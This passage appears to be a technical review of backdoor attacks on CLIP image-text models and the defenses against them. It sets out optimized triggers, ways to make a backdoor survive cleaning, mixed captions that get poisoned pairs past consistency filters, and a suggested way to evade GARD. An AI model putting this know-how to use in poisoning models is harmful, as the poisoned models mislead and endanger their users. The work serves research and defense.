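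This experiment tested one added pattern against one other trigger. A list of hundreds of varied patterns, or a program that generates new ones for every batch, might generalize better. Singh and colleagues are right that adding every structured pattern is infeasible, but they didn't test how well a diverse set would generalize.

### PAR: moving away from the poisoned model

PAR makes no guess about the trigger. It keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model and, for each batch $B$ of trusted pairs, measures how far the image embeddings of the model in training have moved from the frozen copy's,

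$$S_I=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{n\in B}\lVert I_n-I_n^{P}\rVert^2$$

where $I_n$ is the current embedding of image $n$ and $I_n^{P}$ is the frozen model's. $S_T$ is the same quantity for captions. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{PAR}=\mathcal{L}-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{1}[S_I\le\theta]\,S_I+\mathbb{1}[S_T\le\theta]\,S_T\big)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Until the embeddings have moved by $\theta$, training lowers the loss by moving them further. After that, only the contrastive loss remains, and it realigns images with captions.

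The embeddings have length one, so $S_I$ equals two minus twice the average cosine similarity and lies between 0 and 4. The default threshold of 2.15 corresponds to an average similarity of −0.075, so a typical embedding has to end up slightly more than 90 degrees from where it started. The model can recover from this large a change if image and caption embeddings move together, because CLIP's classifications depend only on their positions relative to each other.

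However, distance alone doesn't guarantee that a backdoor is gone. Reversing the sign of every embedding from both encoders would move each one as far as possible from its starting point, with $S_I=S_T=4$, but it would leave every similarity between an image and a caption unchanged, and therefore the backdoor too. PAR's loss doesn't rule out this solution, so PAR's success must come from the path that training takes, which disrupts the learned associations and then restores the ones that the trusted pairs support. The training curves fit this account. The contrastive loss jumps at the start and then recovers, while the ASR falls during the disruption and continues to fall afterward.

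Singh and colleagues set the threshold so that PAR and CleanCLIP had about the same clean accuracy on the ResNet-50 with the striped patch, then used the same threshold for every other trigger and for ViT-B/32. The table gives the residual ASR in percent.

| Trigger | ResNet-50, after PAR | ViT-B/32, after PAR |
|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| Striped patch | 42.4 | 50.1 |
| Noise overlay | 0.0 | 0.0 |
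| Striped overlay | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Triangles overlay | 10.3 | 15.9 |
| Text overlay | 18.1 | 37.3 |

PAR did better than CleanCLIP on all twelve combinations, with about the same clean accuracy. After PAR, the striped patch still worked on two in five images with one encoder and half with the other. The ResNet-50 figure is an average of three runs, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points.

PAR's advantage over CleanCLIP also varies with the attacker's target. When the striped patch targeted "strawberry", CleanCLIP left 72.9% and PAR left 28.8%. When it targeted "refrigerator", the figures were 37.7% and 34.4%, which is no clear difference given the spread between runs.

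Some of PAR's success comes from its learning-rate schedule, which starts high and then drops. When Singh and colleagues reran PAR with CleanCLIP's schedule, the residual ASR rose from 42.4% to 51.5% for the striped patch and from 0.1% to 25.4% for the striped overlay, although the overlay model also kept 1.6 points more clean accuracy. These results don't quite support their conclusion that the schedule has little effect. PAR still beat CleanCLIP in both cases, so its loss function also contributes. But a fair comparison of two cleaning methods has to give both the same freedom to change the weights.

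### What it costs to remove more

A defender can raise the threshold if the remaining ASR is too high. Singh and colleagues did this for the striped patch on ViT-B/32. The last column gives the share of clean images from COCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs, for which the model ranked a correct caption among its top five.

| Threshold $\theta$ | Residual ASR (%) | ImageNet clean accuracy (%) | COCO caption retrieval (%) |
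|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 50.1 | 54.4 | 69.5 |
| 2.25 | 44.2 | 53.4 | 68.6 |
| 2.3 | 40.6 | 52.3 | 65.0 |

Before cleaning, the poisoned model scored 59.8% on ImageNet and 72.5% on COCO. Raising the threshold from its lowest to its highest value lowered these scores by another 2.1 and 4.5 points and cut the remaining attack success rate by less than a fifth. The tradeoff was much better on the ResNet-50, where a high enough threshold completely removed the striped-patch backdoor.

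Changing the trusted data helped more than changing the threshold. When Singh and colleagues replaced the 250,000 real pairs with the same number of synthetic pairs, generated by a text-to-image model, the striped patch's success rate on ViT-B/32 fell from 50.1% to 15.9%. With 500,000 synthetic pairs, it fell to 3.7%. ImageNet accuracy dropped to 50.0% with the smaller synthetic set and 48.0% with the larger one, but COCO retrieval did not get worse. The pattern resembles CleanCLIP at a high learning rate, where the backdoor disappeared as the model lost more of its original ImageNet accuracy. On the larger ViT-L/14, PAR reduced the striped patch's success rate to zero, compared with 84.5% after CleanCLIP, and cut the text overlay's to 17.0%. However, clean accuracy fell by about eight points with PAR and five with CleanCLIP.

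PAR also needs a lot of trusted data, and it works less well if that data is contaminated. With 100,000 pairs instead of 250,000, the striped patch on the ResNet-50 still had an ASR of 56.0%, and with 50,000 pairs the ASR was 76.8%. When Singh and colleagues added 50 images with the striped overlay to the 250,000 trusted pairs, the residual ASR rose from 0.1% to 10.7%. A defender who assembles "clean" data from the same web sources as the training set could easily let in more than 50 poisoned images.

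PAR left the triangle backdoor in ViT-B/32 largely intact, although ImageNet classification did not reveal this. After cleaning, the triangles fooled the ImageNet classifier only 15.9% of the time. Singh and colleagues also had the cleaned model retrieve captions for COCO photographs, counting an attack as successful if a caption about the target appeared in the top five. The attack success rate (ASR) on this test was 91.5%, compared with 99.9% before cleaning. Top-five retrieval is easier to attack than a single classification, but the striped overlay's ASR on the same test was only 1.7%. The cleaned model ranked a correct caption first for 43.4% of clean photographs but only 2.1% of those with triangles. Raising the threshold to 2.3 still left an ASR of 89.2%.

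### Later tests

Defenses that depend on CleanCLIP's distortions continue to appear. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Hossain, Sajeeda et al., 2025) uses an image-segmentation model to identify the classes a backdoor affects, then fine-tunes on a smaller set of pairs chosen for those classes, with the same AutoAugment distortions. It reports residual ASRs between 8.43% and 12.30% on four older triggers. It reports no results for stripes, triangles or text, though Singh and colleagues' results had been public for almost a year, so the method may well share CleanCLIP's weakness.

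Other groups have since tested PAR on triggers that Singh and colleagues didn't try, but all of these triggers come from existing attacks, and none targets PAR itself. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes PAR in a comparison on six attacks. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports that PAR left an ASR of 42.40% on ImageNet with a ViT-B/16 encoder and a printed object as the trigger. That ASR, the clean accuracy beside it and both figures for the undefended model match Singh and colleagues' results for the striped patch on a ResNet-50 to the decimal, so the ImageNet rows can't count as an independent test. The paper also reports residual ASRs of 18% to 58% for PAR on a smaller ten-class dataset. These don't duplicate Singh and colleagues' results, but the problem with the ImageNet rows makes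 it hard to put much weight on them.

The most useful later test is *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated plain fine-tuning, CleanCLIP, PAR and InverTune on six attacks and two encoders. The first three defenses each used 500,000 trusted pairs. Every defense failed on at least one attack. The attacks included BadVision, whose trigger is an optimized, nearly invisible change to the whole image.

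InverTune searches for a perturbation that makes the model misclassify many images, takes the class that gains the most predictions as the attacker's target, and reconstructs a trigger for that class before cleaning the model. Wang and colleagues found that a trigger spread over the whole image made InverTune identify the wrong class, so the cleaning was also aimed at the wrong class. InverTune depends on an assumption about the trigger's shape, even though it uses no list of distortions.

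GARD replaces the fixed list of augmentations with distortions computed from the suspect model. For each trusted image, it searches for the slight change to the whole image that moves the embedding furthest, and separately for the square patch that does the same. It then trains the model to give the altered images their original embeddings. In a preliminary test on 256 images, the search was given neither the trigger nor the target. On the BadVision model, the whole-image search raised the probability of the attacker's class by 30.61 points, and the patch search raised it by 0.03. On BadCLIP, whose trigger is a small patch in the corner, the patch search raised it by 3.43 points and the whole-image search by 0.11. The patch didn't need to match the trigger's size or position.

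GARD left an ASR below 1% in all twelve combinations of attack and encoder. It finds its distortions by searching the model, so an attacker can't evade it simply by choosing a pattern that is missing from a list. But GARD still depends on the two kinds of change it searches for. When Wang and colleagues removed the patch search, it no longer protected against BadCLIP, and when they removed the whole-image search, it no longer protected against BadVision. The six attacks tested include a wave pattern, which is the closest of them to stripes, but not Singh and colleagues' triangles or text. Red letters at half opacity are a natural next trigger to try against GARD because they are neither a slight change to the whole image nor a square patch.

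## Triggers optimized to survive fine-tuning on clean data

Stripes and printed text survive CleanCLIP because its distortions leave them mostly intact. An attacker can also look for a trigger that fine-tuning on clean data is unlikely to remove. BadCLIP uses a 16×16-pixel patch, about 0.5% of the image, and optimizes it until the model represents a patched photo much as it represents a photo of the target.

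One idea behind *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is that a good trigger should need only small weight changes. A clean model doesn't associate a patch of random noise with a target label such as "banana", so poisoning has to create that link. This takes large weight changes, which a detector can notice and fine-tuning can reverse. If the patch already moves image embeddings toward those of banana captions, poisoning can strengthen the link with much smaller changes.

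The other idea is to keep the model from forgetting the backdoor by giving patched photos nearly the same embeddings as real photos of the target, such as bananas. To keep the model useful, a defender has to fine-tune it on clean data that resembles its original training data, which includes captioned photos of bananas. The training that keeps real banana photos close to their captions in embedding space should keep patched photos there too.

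### The three loss terms

The attacker freezes the original CLIP model and changes only the pixels of the patch. Let $I_i$ be the embedding of photo $i$, $\hat I_i$ the embedding of the same photo with the patch, $T_i^\star$ that of a banana caption and $I_i^\star$ that of a real banana photo. The caption term is the usual contrastive loss, with a banana caption in place of the photo's own:

$$L_t=-\sum_i\log\frac{\exp(\langle\hat I_i,T_i^\star\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\langle\hat I_i,T_j\rangle/\tau)}$$

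It is low when the patched photo is much closer to the banana caption than to the other captions in the batch. The remaining terms compare images with images, using a distance $d$:

$$L_p=\sum_i d(\hat I_i,I_i^\star)\qquad L_n=-\sum_i d(\hat I_i,I_i)$$

$L_p$ pulls patched photos toward real banana photos, and $L_n$ pushes each one away from its own unpatched version. The full objective is

$$L=L_t+\lambda_1\max(0,\;L_p+\lambda_2L_n+\eta)$$

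with $\lambda_1=500$, $\lambda_2=1$ and $\eta=1$. The part inside the maximum becomes zero once patched photos are closer to bananas than to their originals by the margin $\eta$, and then only the caption term still shapes the patch.

The attacker pastes the finished patch in the center of the chosen photos and pairs them with real banana captions from the dataset, so the captions don't match the photos. In one example from the supplementary material of *BadCLIP*, a photo of a plant with red berries has a caption about a baby eating a banana. A third of the photos are ones the model already comes close to classifying as bananas, a third are the ones it scores as least similar to bananas, and the rest are chosen at random.

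### An example with angles

Suppose embeddings lie in a plane. The banana caption points to 0° and the dog caption to 90°, so the model labels an image "banana" if its embedding's angle is below 45°. Suppose also that the embedding of a patched dog photo is the sum of a dog part, with length 1 and direction 90°, and a patch part with direction 0°. The length of the patch part then determines the embedding's angle.

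In the original model, a noise patch contributes nothing and the photo stays at 90°. An optimized patch produces some of the features of a banana, so suppose its contribution has length 1.5. Poisoning increases the contribution of each patch to length 3. Cleaning then removes 73% of what poisoning added.

| Image | Original model | After poisoning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with noise patch | 90° | 18° | 51° |
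| Dog with optimized patch | 34° | 18° | 28° |

The noise patch loses most of its effect because all of that effect came from poisoning. Clean training also works against it, since every update that strengthens the link between dog features and dog captions pulls the patched dog back toward 90°. These updates pull on the dog with the optimized patch too, but that patch produces banana features, and banana photos in the clean data keep those features pointing to 0°. Even if cleaning removed everything poisoning added, the photo with the optimized patch would return to 34° and the model would still call it a banana. To move it further, cleaning would have to weaken the model's response to banana features, which would make the model worse on real bananas.

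The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the optimized patch fools the model before any poisoning, which would make it an adversarial patch. Liang and colleagues call this the ideal case for their method, but they leave the clean model's ASR blank in their main results table. We therefore can't tell how much of BadCLIP's persistence comes from a backdoor and how much from a weakness CLIP already had without testing the patch on the original model.

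### How well the backdoor survives

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on 500,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, 1,500 of them poisoned. They then cleaned it with 100,000 trusted pairs (though the supplementary material lists 10,000), using either the contrastive loss alone or CleanCLIP. The table gives the ASR on ImageNet in percent. TrojVQA is an older attack that optimizes a patch toward a single caption and adds a trigger word to the text.

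| Attack | Undefended | After plain fine-tuning | After CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 96.34 | 64.52 | 17.13 |
| Noise overlay | 97.69 | 57.85 | 18.43 |
| TrojVQA | 98.21 | 84.50 | 44.30 |
| BadCLIP | 98.81 | 92.50 | 89.60 |

CleanCLIP reduced the clean accuracy of the model poisoned with BadCLIP from 58.60% to 53.98%. An unpoisoned model lost about as much, falling from 59.69% to 55.44%, so a defender could not have told from clean accuracy that the cleaning had failed.

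The setup may have affected these cleaning results in two ways. First, ten passes over poisoned data at a learning rate of 1e-6 may produce a shallower backdoor than training from scratch. Plain fine-tuning cut the ASR by a third here, whereas Bansal and colleagues found that it hardly weakened a noise patch in models trained from scratch. Second, BadCLIP used a learning rate of 4.5e-6 for cleaning, to preserve clean accuracy. That is less than half the lowest rate at which Singh and colleagues reported results for CleanCLIP, and their striped patch survived low rates far better than high ones. The experiments differ in other ways, but BadCLIP's 89.60% ASR may be due as much to gentle cleaning as to the patch.

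The ablation below shows which parts of the attack help it survive fine-tuning. All versions have almost the same ASR without a defense, so the differences in the last column reflect persistence rather than strength.

| Patch optimized with | Undefended ASR (%) | ASR after CleanCLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Caption term only | 98.52 | 74.47 |
| Photo terms only | 97.17 | 65.24 |
| All three terms | 98.62 | 87.56 |
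| All three terms, with chosen photos | 98.81 | 89.60 |

Each idea works alone, but they work better together. Optimizing the patch toward template captions such as "a photo of a banana" left 60.96% of attacks successful after CleanCLIP, compared with 72.53% for natural captions from the dataset. Applying AutoAugment to the photos and word changes to the captions during optimization raised the success rate to 74.47%. CleanCLIP uses the same kinds of distortion, but the attack distorts each photo before adding the patch, so the patch itself is never distorted during optimization.

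The choice of photos had a larger effect than the two-point difference in the ablation suggests. With a patch optimized only toward captions, poisoning random photos left an ASR of 72.53% after CleanCLIP, and poisoning the mixture left 78.44%. Poisoning only the photos that the model nearly called bananas left 24.54%, although the undefended ASR was still 95.97%. A likely reason for the drop is that the near-banana photos already contain something banana-like, so the model can fit the captions without relying much on the patch. An attacker who tuned on undefended ASR alone would have seen a difference of less than four points between the best and worst choices.

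### Cleaning data from elsewhere, new classifiers and a detector

BadCLIP's backdoor mostly survived cleaning with trusted data from other sources, which might be expected to remove it because such data would resemble the poisoned data less. Cleaning the model with 100,000 pairs from SBU Captions, a different collection of captioned web photos, reduced the noise patch's ASR to 10.51%, but BadCLIP's remained at 87.21%. With 85,000 pairs from COCO, BadCLIP's ASR was 79.96%. Clean accuracy dropped to about 49% in both cases, a larger loss than with Conceptual Captions, and the defender gained little protection against BadCLIP.

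BadCLIP's backdoor also carried over to a new classifier. In a linear probe, the user discards the text encoder, freezes the image encoder and trains a simple classifier on its embeddings, here with 50,000 labeled ImageNet photos. BadCLIP's ASR in this test was 99.14%, or 66.40% if the defender ran CleanCLIP first, while the five older attacks had ASRs of 0.18% or less. This fits the idea behind the photo terms. An ordinary backdoor moves triggered images close to the banana captions, which may not be near any banana photos, so a classifier trained on banana photos won't necessarily put the triggered images in the same class. BadCLIP's patched photos are close to the banana photos themselves.

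The size of the effect is less certain. A later test from the same research line, with the same poisoning recipe, gave 76.00% for BadCLIP on the ImageNet linear probe, 23 points below the original figure but still far above the older attacks.

DECREE, a detector for image encoders, searches for the smallest patch that gives unrelated images similar embeddings. In a backdoored encoder, a small patch is usually enough. DECREE divides the size of the patch it finds by the largest possible size and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. The clean encoder scored 0.167, the noise overlay 0.048 and TrojVQA 0.017. BadCLIP scored 0.136, so DECREE did not flag it. A single score for each attack is weak evidence, and in the later test DECREE flagged BadCLIP 30% of the time, compared with 80% for the noise patch.

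### What BadCLIP++ adds

*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) replaces BadCLIP's colored patch with a black-and-white pattern like a QR code, placed at random positions. Instead of replacing captions, it inserts a banana-related phrase into each photo's original caption. This helps the pairs pass filters but weakens the backdoor, and much of the method compensates for that loss.

Two terms shape the trigger while the model stays frozen. The clustering term is the average squared distance between each triggered image's embedding and the mean of all of them, $\bar v^{trig}$:

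$$L_{T2T}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\hat I_i-\bar v^{trig}\rVert^2$$

It makes the trigger dominate whatever else is in the picture. The centering term moves the whole cluster toward the mean embedding of real target photos, $\bar v^\star$, and stops when the squared distance falls below a tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$L_{MPE}=\max\big(\lVert\bar v^{trig}-\bar v^\star\rVert^2-\epsilon,\;0\big)$$

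BadCLIP's photo terms compare each triggered image with one banana photo and one original image. The new terms act on the cluster as a whole, and Liang and colleagues expect this to make them less sensitive to the choice of examples. A third trigger term, kept from BadCLIP, pulls triggered images toward banana captions.

The other additions change the loss that trains the model, so only a training-control attacker can use them. One increases the similarity of every poisoned image to its poisoned caption. The other is elastic weight consolidation, a penalty on moving weights away from their original values:

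$$L_{EWC}=\sum_n F_n(\Theta_n-\Theta_{0,n})^2$$

Here $\Theta_{0,n}$ is the original value of weight $n$, and $F_n$ estimates how much the model's ordinary abilities depend on that weight. The table gives the ASR in percent as the parts are added one at a time.

| Version | Undefended | After plain fine-tuning | After CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 98.81 | 92.50 | 89.60 |
| With mixed captions | 63.22 | 51.37 | 23.95 |
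| Plus centering | 84.30 | 81.83 | 55.08 |
| Plus clustering | 91.82 | 89.61 | 66.23 |
| Plus selection of captions near the target | 98.92 | 93.41 | 81.13 |
| Plus pair-alignment loss | 99.99 | 97.34 | 99.98 |
| Plus weight penalty (full BadCLIP++) | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.98 |

The versions in the first five rows need no change to the training loss. The strongest version a data-only attacker could use has an ASR of 81.13% after CleanCLIP, below BadCLIP's 89.60%. Its captions are better disguised, but it isn't more persistent. The jump to 99.98% comes from the pair-alignment loss. The headline result for BadCLIP++ therefore applies to an attacker who trains and publishes a model, and it is little evidence about planted web images.

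A data-only attacker is also handicapped by not knowing the victim's model. The BadCLIP++ paper tested this by building poisons on a ResNet-50 CLIP and using them, without the special losses, to poison other models. In linear probes, BadCLIP++ had an ASR of 98.74% on a ViT-B/32 CLIP and between 76.92% and 86.11% on three other image-text models. On the ViT-B/32, BadCLIP had 89.26% and a noise patch had 0.05%. The optimized trigger therefore transfers to other models, although these figures don't include any cleaning.

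### The theorem, premise by premise

The supplementary material of BadCLIP includes a theorem about persistence. It assumes that clean training and the backdoor never push the weights in opposing directions, and concludes that a small step of clean training would not raise the backdoor's loss. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, which BadCLIP++ tries to prove.

A gradient is the direction in which changing the weights raises a loss fastest, and training steps the opposite way. If the gradients of two losses point in similar directions, a small step that lowers one also lowers the other. Let $\bar v^{neg}$ be the mean embedding of photos that don't show the target, and define

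$$u=\bar v^\star-\bar v^{neg},\qquad\Delta=\bar v^{trig}-\bar v^\star,\qquad m=\lVert u\rVert$$

So $m$ is the distance between bananas and everything else, and $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the distance between triggered images and bananas. The theorem states that if $\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\varepsilon$ and $m>\kappa(G)\,\varepsilon$, then

$$\langle\nabla L_{clean},\nabla L_{bd}\rangle\ge 0$$

where $L_{clean}$ is the contrastive loss on clean pairs and $L_{bd}$ is the same loss on poisoned pairs. The matrix $G$ describes how changes in the weights move the embeddings, and $\kappa(G)$ is the ratio between its strongest and weakest effects. For one clean step at learning rate $\eta$, the change in the backdoor's loss then satisfies

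$$\Delta L_{bd}\le-\eta\,\langle g_{bd},g_{ft}\rangle+\tfrac12\,\kappa_{bd}\,\eta^2\lVert g_{ft}\rVert^2$$

Here $g_{bd}$ and $g_{ft}$ are the two gradients and $\kappa_{bd}$ bounds the curvature of the backdoor's loss, meaning how fast its gradient changes as the weights move. If the first term is negative and the step is small enough, the loss doesn't rise. (The paper's abstract describes this as a bound on attack success, but the quantity it bounds is the loss.)

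**BadCLIP++ claims that triggered images form a tight cluster at the target's center.** Its proof lets every embedding move freely toward the mean, but a real attacker can only change one small black-and-white pattern that all the images share. The paper also assumes without proof that training can drive the centering loss to zero. Its plots support the direction of the claim. In a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the ellipse around the triggered images was 28% smaller for BadCLIP++ than for BadCLIP. However, the ellipse was still far from a point, and this kind of map doesn't preserve distances.

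The argument requires bananas to be far enough from everything else. Embeddings of length one are at most 2 apart, so $m$ can't exceed 2. If the ratio $\kappa(G)$ were 100, the center of the triggered images would have to lie within 0.02 of the center of the bananas. Large networks can easily have ratios much higher than 100, and Liang and colleagues don't report measuring $\kappa(G)$.

The weakest point in the proof is its use of a single matrix, $G$, to describe how weight changes affect both clean and triggered images. The same weight change can move the embeddings of a clean banana photo and a dog photo with a QR code in different directions, because the two images activate different parts of the network. Using one $G$ for both therefore assumes much of what the proof sets out to show. The proof also replaces the true gradients with simpler stand-ins, $u$ and $u+\Delta$, which it defines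 rather than derives from the contrastive loss.

The paper also measures real gradients, and these measurements are more informative than the proof. The table gives the cosine of the angle between the clean and backdoor gradients, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

| Model | Mean cosine | Share of batches with a positive cosine |
|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | 0.0349 | 75.0% |
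| BadCLIP++ after clean fine-tuning | 0.0449 | 92.2% |
| BadCLIP | −0.0014 | 42.2% |
| BadCLIP after clean fine-tuning | −0.0080 | 39.1% |

For BadCLIP++, the average angle between the clean-training and backdoor gradients is about 88 degrees, so the two are almost independent, though they conflict slightly in a quarter of batches. For BadCLIP, the gradients opposed each other in more than half of the batches, so the assumption in its theorem was false. BadCLIP nevertheless kept an ASR of 89.60% after CleanCLIP. Near-independence may be enough for a backdoor to survive gentle cleaning, since the clean-data gradients then do not strongly oppose it.

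The theorem assumes that cleaning takes small steps and that each step stays inside a trust region, a neighborhood of the poisoned weights where the theorem's approximations hold. According to the paper, the pair-alignment loss and the weight penalty enforce this in practice. But they act while the attacker is training, and the defender uses a different loss and can choose any learning rate.

The paper's own measurements show how small the steps have to be. The bound guarantees that the backdoor's loss won't rise only if

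$$\eta\le\frac{2\cos\theta\,\lVert g_{bd}\rVert}{\kappa_{bd}\,\lVert g_{ft}\rVert}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients. The measured curvature of BadCLIP++ is $1.6\times10^5$ and its mean cosine is 0.0349. If the two gradients have equal length, the largest safe learning rate is about $4.4\times10^{-7}$. The cleaning runs used $4.5\times10^{-6}$, ten times as much, with an optimizer that rescales every weight's update and often moves much further than a plain gradient step. They also took about 15,600 steps, while the theorem covers one.

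The bound describes a worst case, so a backdoor may survive even when the limit is exceeded. But the theorem then can't explain why it survives. This applies even to the paper's own result of 99.98%, which is an experimental finding about one cleaning schedule.

The theorem's premise does not hold under stronger cleaning. PAR is designed to move the model out of the neighborhood the theorem assumes, using a loss term that the theorem leaves out. Running CleanCLIP at a higher learning rate is a simpler way to do something similar. The paper tests nineteen defenses, including four fine-tuning methods, but it runs all four at a learning rate of 4.5e-6 and does not test PAR. Neither the theorem nor the tests therefore cover the stronger cleaning that is most likely to succeed.

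### Changing the captions: CleanerCLIP

Xun, Liang and colleagues (2024) designed the defense *CleanerCLIP* with BadCLIP in mind. They argued that CleanCLIP breaks up the separate clusters that ordinary triggers create, but that BadCLIP creates no such cluster because it uses the target's own region. CleanCLIP's text distortions also change too little of a caption's meaning to break the link between trigger and target.

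CleanerCLIP adds a loss that trains the model to distinguish small changes in meaning. In each pass through the data, it samples trusted captions and extracts the subject, relation and object from each. It uses these to write one accurate short caption and another with one error, such as a different noun, verb or adjective. The replacement words come from lists of 3,000 terms built with WordNet, a lexical database, and ChatGPT. Training then pulls each image toward its accurate short caption and away from the inaccurate ones, alongside CleanCLIP's usual losses. The trigger is in the image, but the backdoor depends on the embeddings of captions about the target, which this training shifts.

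Xun and colleagues reduced BadCLIP's ASR from 99.27% to 17.85%, using 500,000 trusted pairs and altering 3,000 captions in each pass. Clean accuracy fell from 58.77% to 51.29%, a drop about one point larger than CleanCLIP's. Altering 50 captions was enough to counter a noise patch, but BadCLIP required 2,000 to 3,000.

The BadCLIP++ paper reports quite different figures. After CleanerCLIP, BadCLIP had an ASR of only 1.61%, while BadCLIP++ had 96.32%. The attackers ran the defense with 100,000 trusted pairs and altered 200 captions in each round, less than a tenth of what Xun and colleagues used against BadCLIP. Even with this weaker setup, the defense worked better against BadCLIP than it had for Xun and colleagues. It worked much worse against the noise patch, which kept an ASR of 38.77%, compared with 0.45% in their tests. The noise patch was thus harder to remove than BadCLIP, the reverse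 of what they found, and the difference in settings doesn't obviously explain why. Siyuan Liang is an author of all three papers, so rivalry between groups doesn't explain it either.

The 96.32% is thus good evidence that BadCLIP++ survives a light version of CleanerCLIP, but not that it would survive the version with thousands of altered captions. The paper's other fine-tuning defense, TSC, doesn't help judge the attack, because even the plain noise patch still had an ASR of 93.89% after it.

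The BadCLIP++ abstract reports that the attack's ASR stays above 99.90% under all nineteen defenses. The CleanerCLIP result contradicts this, as does the result for SafeCLIP, a robust training method that is also one of the nineteen. SafeCLIP cut the ASR to 0.37%, but it is hardly practical because it also reduced clean accuracy to about 15%.

### Searching the model for the trigger

Other defenses look for the weakness the attacker has created instead of relying on clean training to remove the backdoor. InverTune uses the model's mistakes on perturbed images to guess the attacker's target. Sun and colleagues found that this works because, in a backdoored model, both perturbed and triggered images move closer to the target's caption than to their own captions.

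InverTune then reconstructs the trigger as a mask and a pattern. It optimizes them to pull images toward the target's caption while changing the images' embeddings no more than necessary, keeping the images visually similar to the originals and keeping the mask small. Next, it compares how neurons respond to clean images and to images with the reconstructed trigger. It groups the neurons that react most and fine-tunes only those, so that their activity becomes the same with and without the trigger. A further loss term keeps the model's overall image-text similarities close to their values before fine-tuning.

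This reduced BadCLIP's ASR from 98.36% to 0.49% with a tenth of the clean data that earlier methods used. Sun and colleagues report a 17.78% improvement over existing defenses. If that figure is in percentage points, the best of those defenses, which included PAR, left BadCLIP's ASR at roughly 18%, far below the 89.60% in the original BadCLIP paper's cleaning test.

Sun and colleagues found that triggered images cluster separately from real photos of the target. This raises a doubt about how BadCLIP works, because its photo terms aim to bring the two together. Plots in the BadCLIP++ paper also show BadCLIP's triggered images still well away from the real banana photos. BadCLIP apparently only partly closed this gap, which may have left InverTune a clearer signal. BadCLIP++ closes more of it, which by itself would make it a harder test for InverTune. But a trigger closer to the target should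 also make the target easier to guess from the model's mistakes, and it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

GARD trains the model to ignore the patches that shift its embeddings the most, without guessing the target. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this training almost entirely removed BadCLIP.

If part of BadCLIP's strength comes from a weakness that CLIP had before the attack, reversing the poisoning can't remove that weakness, but training against the strongest patches can. BadCLIP's optimization also makes the model respond sharply to a small patch, which is what GARD searches for. To evade GARD, an attacker who controls training could run the same search while poisoning the model and penalize any large response to patches other than the real trigger, so that the search would find nothing useful. Neither the BadCLIP objective nor the BadCLIP++ objective contains such a term.

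## Poisoned pairs that pass image-caption consistency filters

BadCLIP's backdoor resists removal after training, but its poisoned pairs put captions about bananas under photos of other things. A defender who compared each caption with its image before training could remove most of these pairs and prevent the backdoor. A consistency filter automates this by scoring how well each caption fits its image and dropping the pairs with the worst scores.

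### Three ways to score a pair

The score that takes the least compute is the cosine similarity between a pretrained CLIP model's embeddings of the image and the caption. When LAION built LAION-400M in 2021, it kept only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.3. It did this to clean up web data, not to stop attackers, and it scored the images that were online at the time. An attacker who later buys a lapsed domain and replaces an image avoids that check, unless whoever downloads the dataset scores the pairs again.

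VDC (Versatile Data Cleanser, 2024) checks each pair with questions instead of a single number. A model writes questions based on the caption, a vision-language model answers them from the image, and the filter drops pairs whose answers disagree with the caption too often. Liang and colleagues tested VDC against their BadCLIP++ attack, using five questions per pair and dropping pairs that scored below 0.25. If the score is the share of answers that agree with the caption, a pair survives when at least two of the five agree.

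The third method, from Huang and colleagues, scores how isolated a pair is. It compares an image's distance to its $k$ nearest neighbors in embedding space with those neighbors' distances to their own neighbors. A ratio well above one means the image sits in a sparse region. This method never compares the image with its caption, so it measures how unusual a pair is rather than how consistent. Researchers still test it alongside the other two because it also discards suspicious pairs before the final training run.

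### A worked example

Suppose a defender discards image-caption pairs whose CLIP similarity is below 0.3. A photo of a dog on a beach scores 0.33 with "a dog on a beach" and 0.10 with "a ripe banana". An attacker adds a patch optimized to resemble a banana in CLIP's embedding space, which raises the second score to 0.23, still below the cut-off, and leaves the first unchanged.

The attacker could also mix the two texts into "a dog a ripe banana on a beach". Suppose the embedding of this caption is the sum of the embeddings of its two parts, rescaled to length one. If the two embeddings have a similarity of 0.6, their sum has length $\sqrt{1+1+2\times0.6}\approx1.79$. The patched photo's similarity to the mixed caption is then $(0.33+0.23)/1.79\approx0.31$.

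| Photo | Caption | Similarity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | "a dog on a beach" | 0.33 | kept |
| Dog with plain patch | "a ripe banana" | 0.10 | dropped |
| Dog with optimized patch | "a ripe banana" | 0.23 | dropped |
| Dog with plain patch | mixed caption | 0.24 | dropped |
| Dog with optimized patch | mixed caption | 0.31 | kept |

These invented numbers illustrate why a strong patch may not be enough if the caption shares nothing with the rest of the picture. The result also depends on the encoder. If the patch had raised the banana score to 0.30 on the defender's own model, the plain banana caption would have passed too. An attacker who knows which public encoder the filter uses can optimize the patch on it.

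### Inserting the target into a true caption

BadCLIP++ uses mixed captions like the one in the last row, with the phrase about the target at a random position. Most of the caption is still true, so its text embedding stays near the image embedding. Mixed captions should also help poisoned pairs get past VDC, because some of its questions will be about the dog and the beach.

Liang and colleagues tried six ways of adding the target, with the same trigger and poisoning rate each time:

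| How the caption mentions the target | Undefended ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| Phrase at a random position | 91.82 |
| Rewriting by a large language model | 79.56 |
| Phrase appended at the end | 71.63 |
| Grammatical aside inside the sentence | 0.53 |
| Target word spelled with look-alike letters | 0.03 |
| Target word split by invisible characters | 0.03 |

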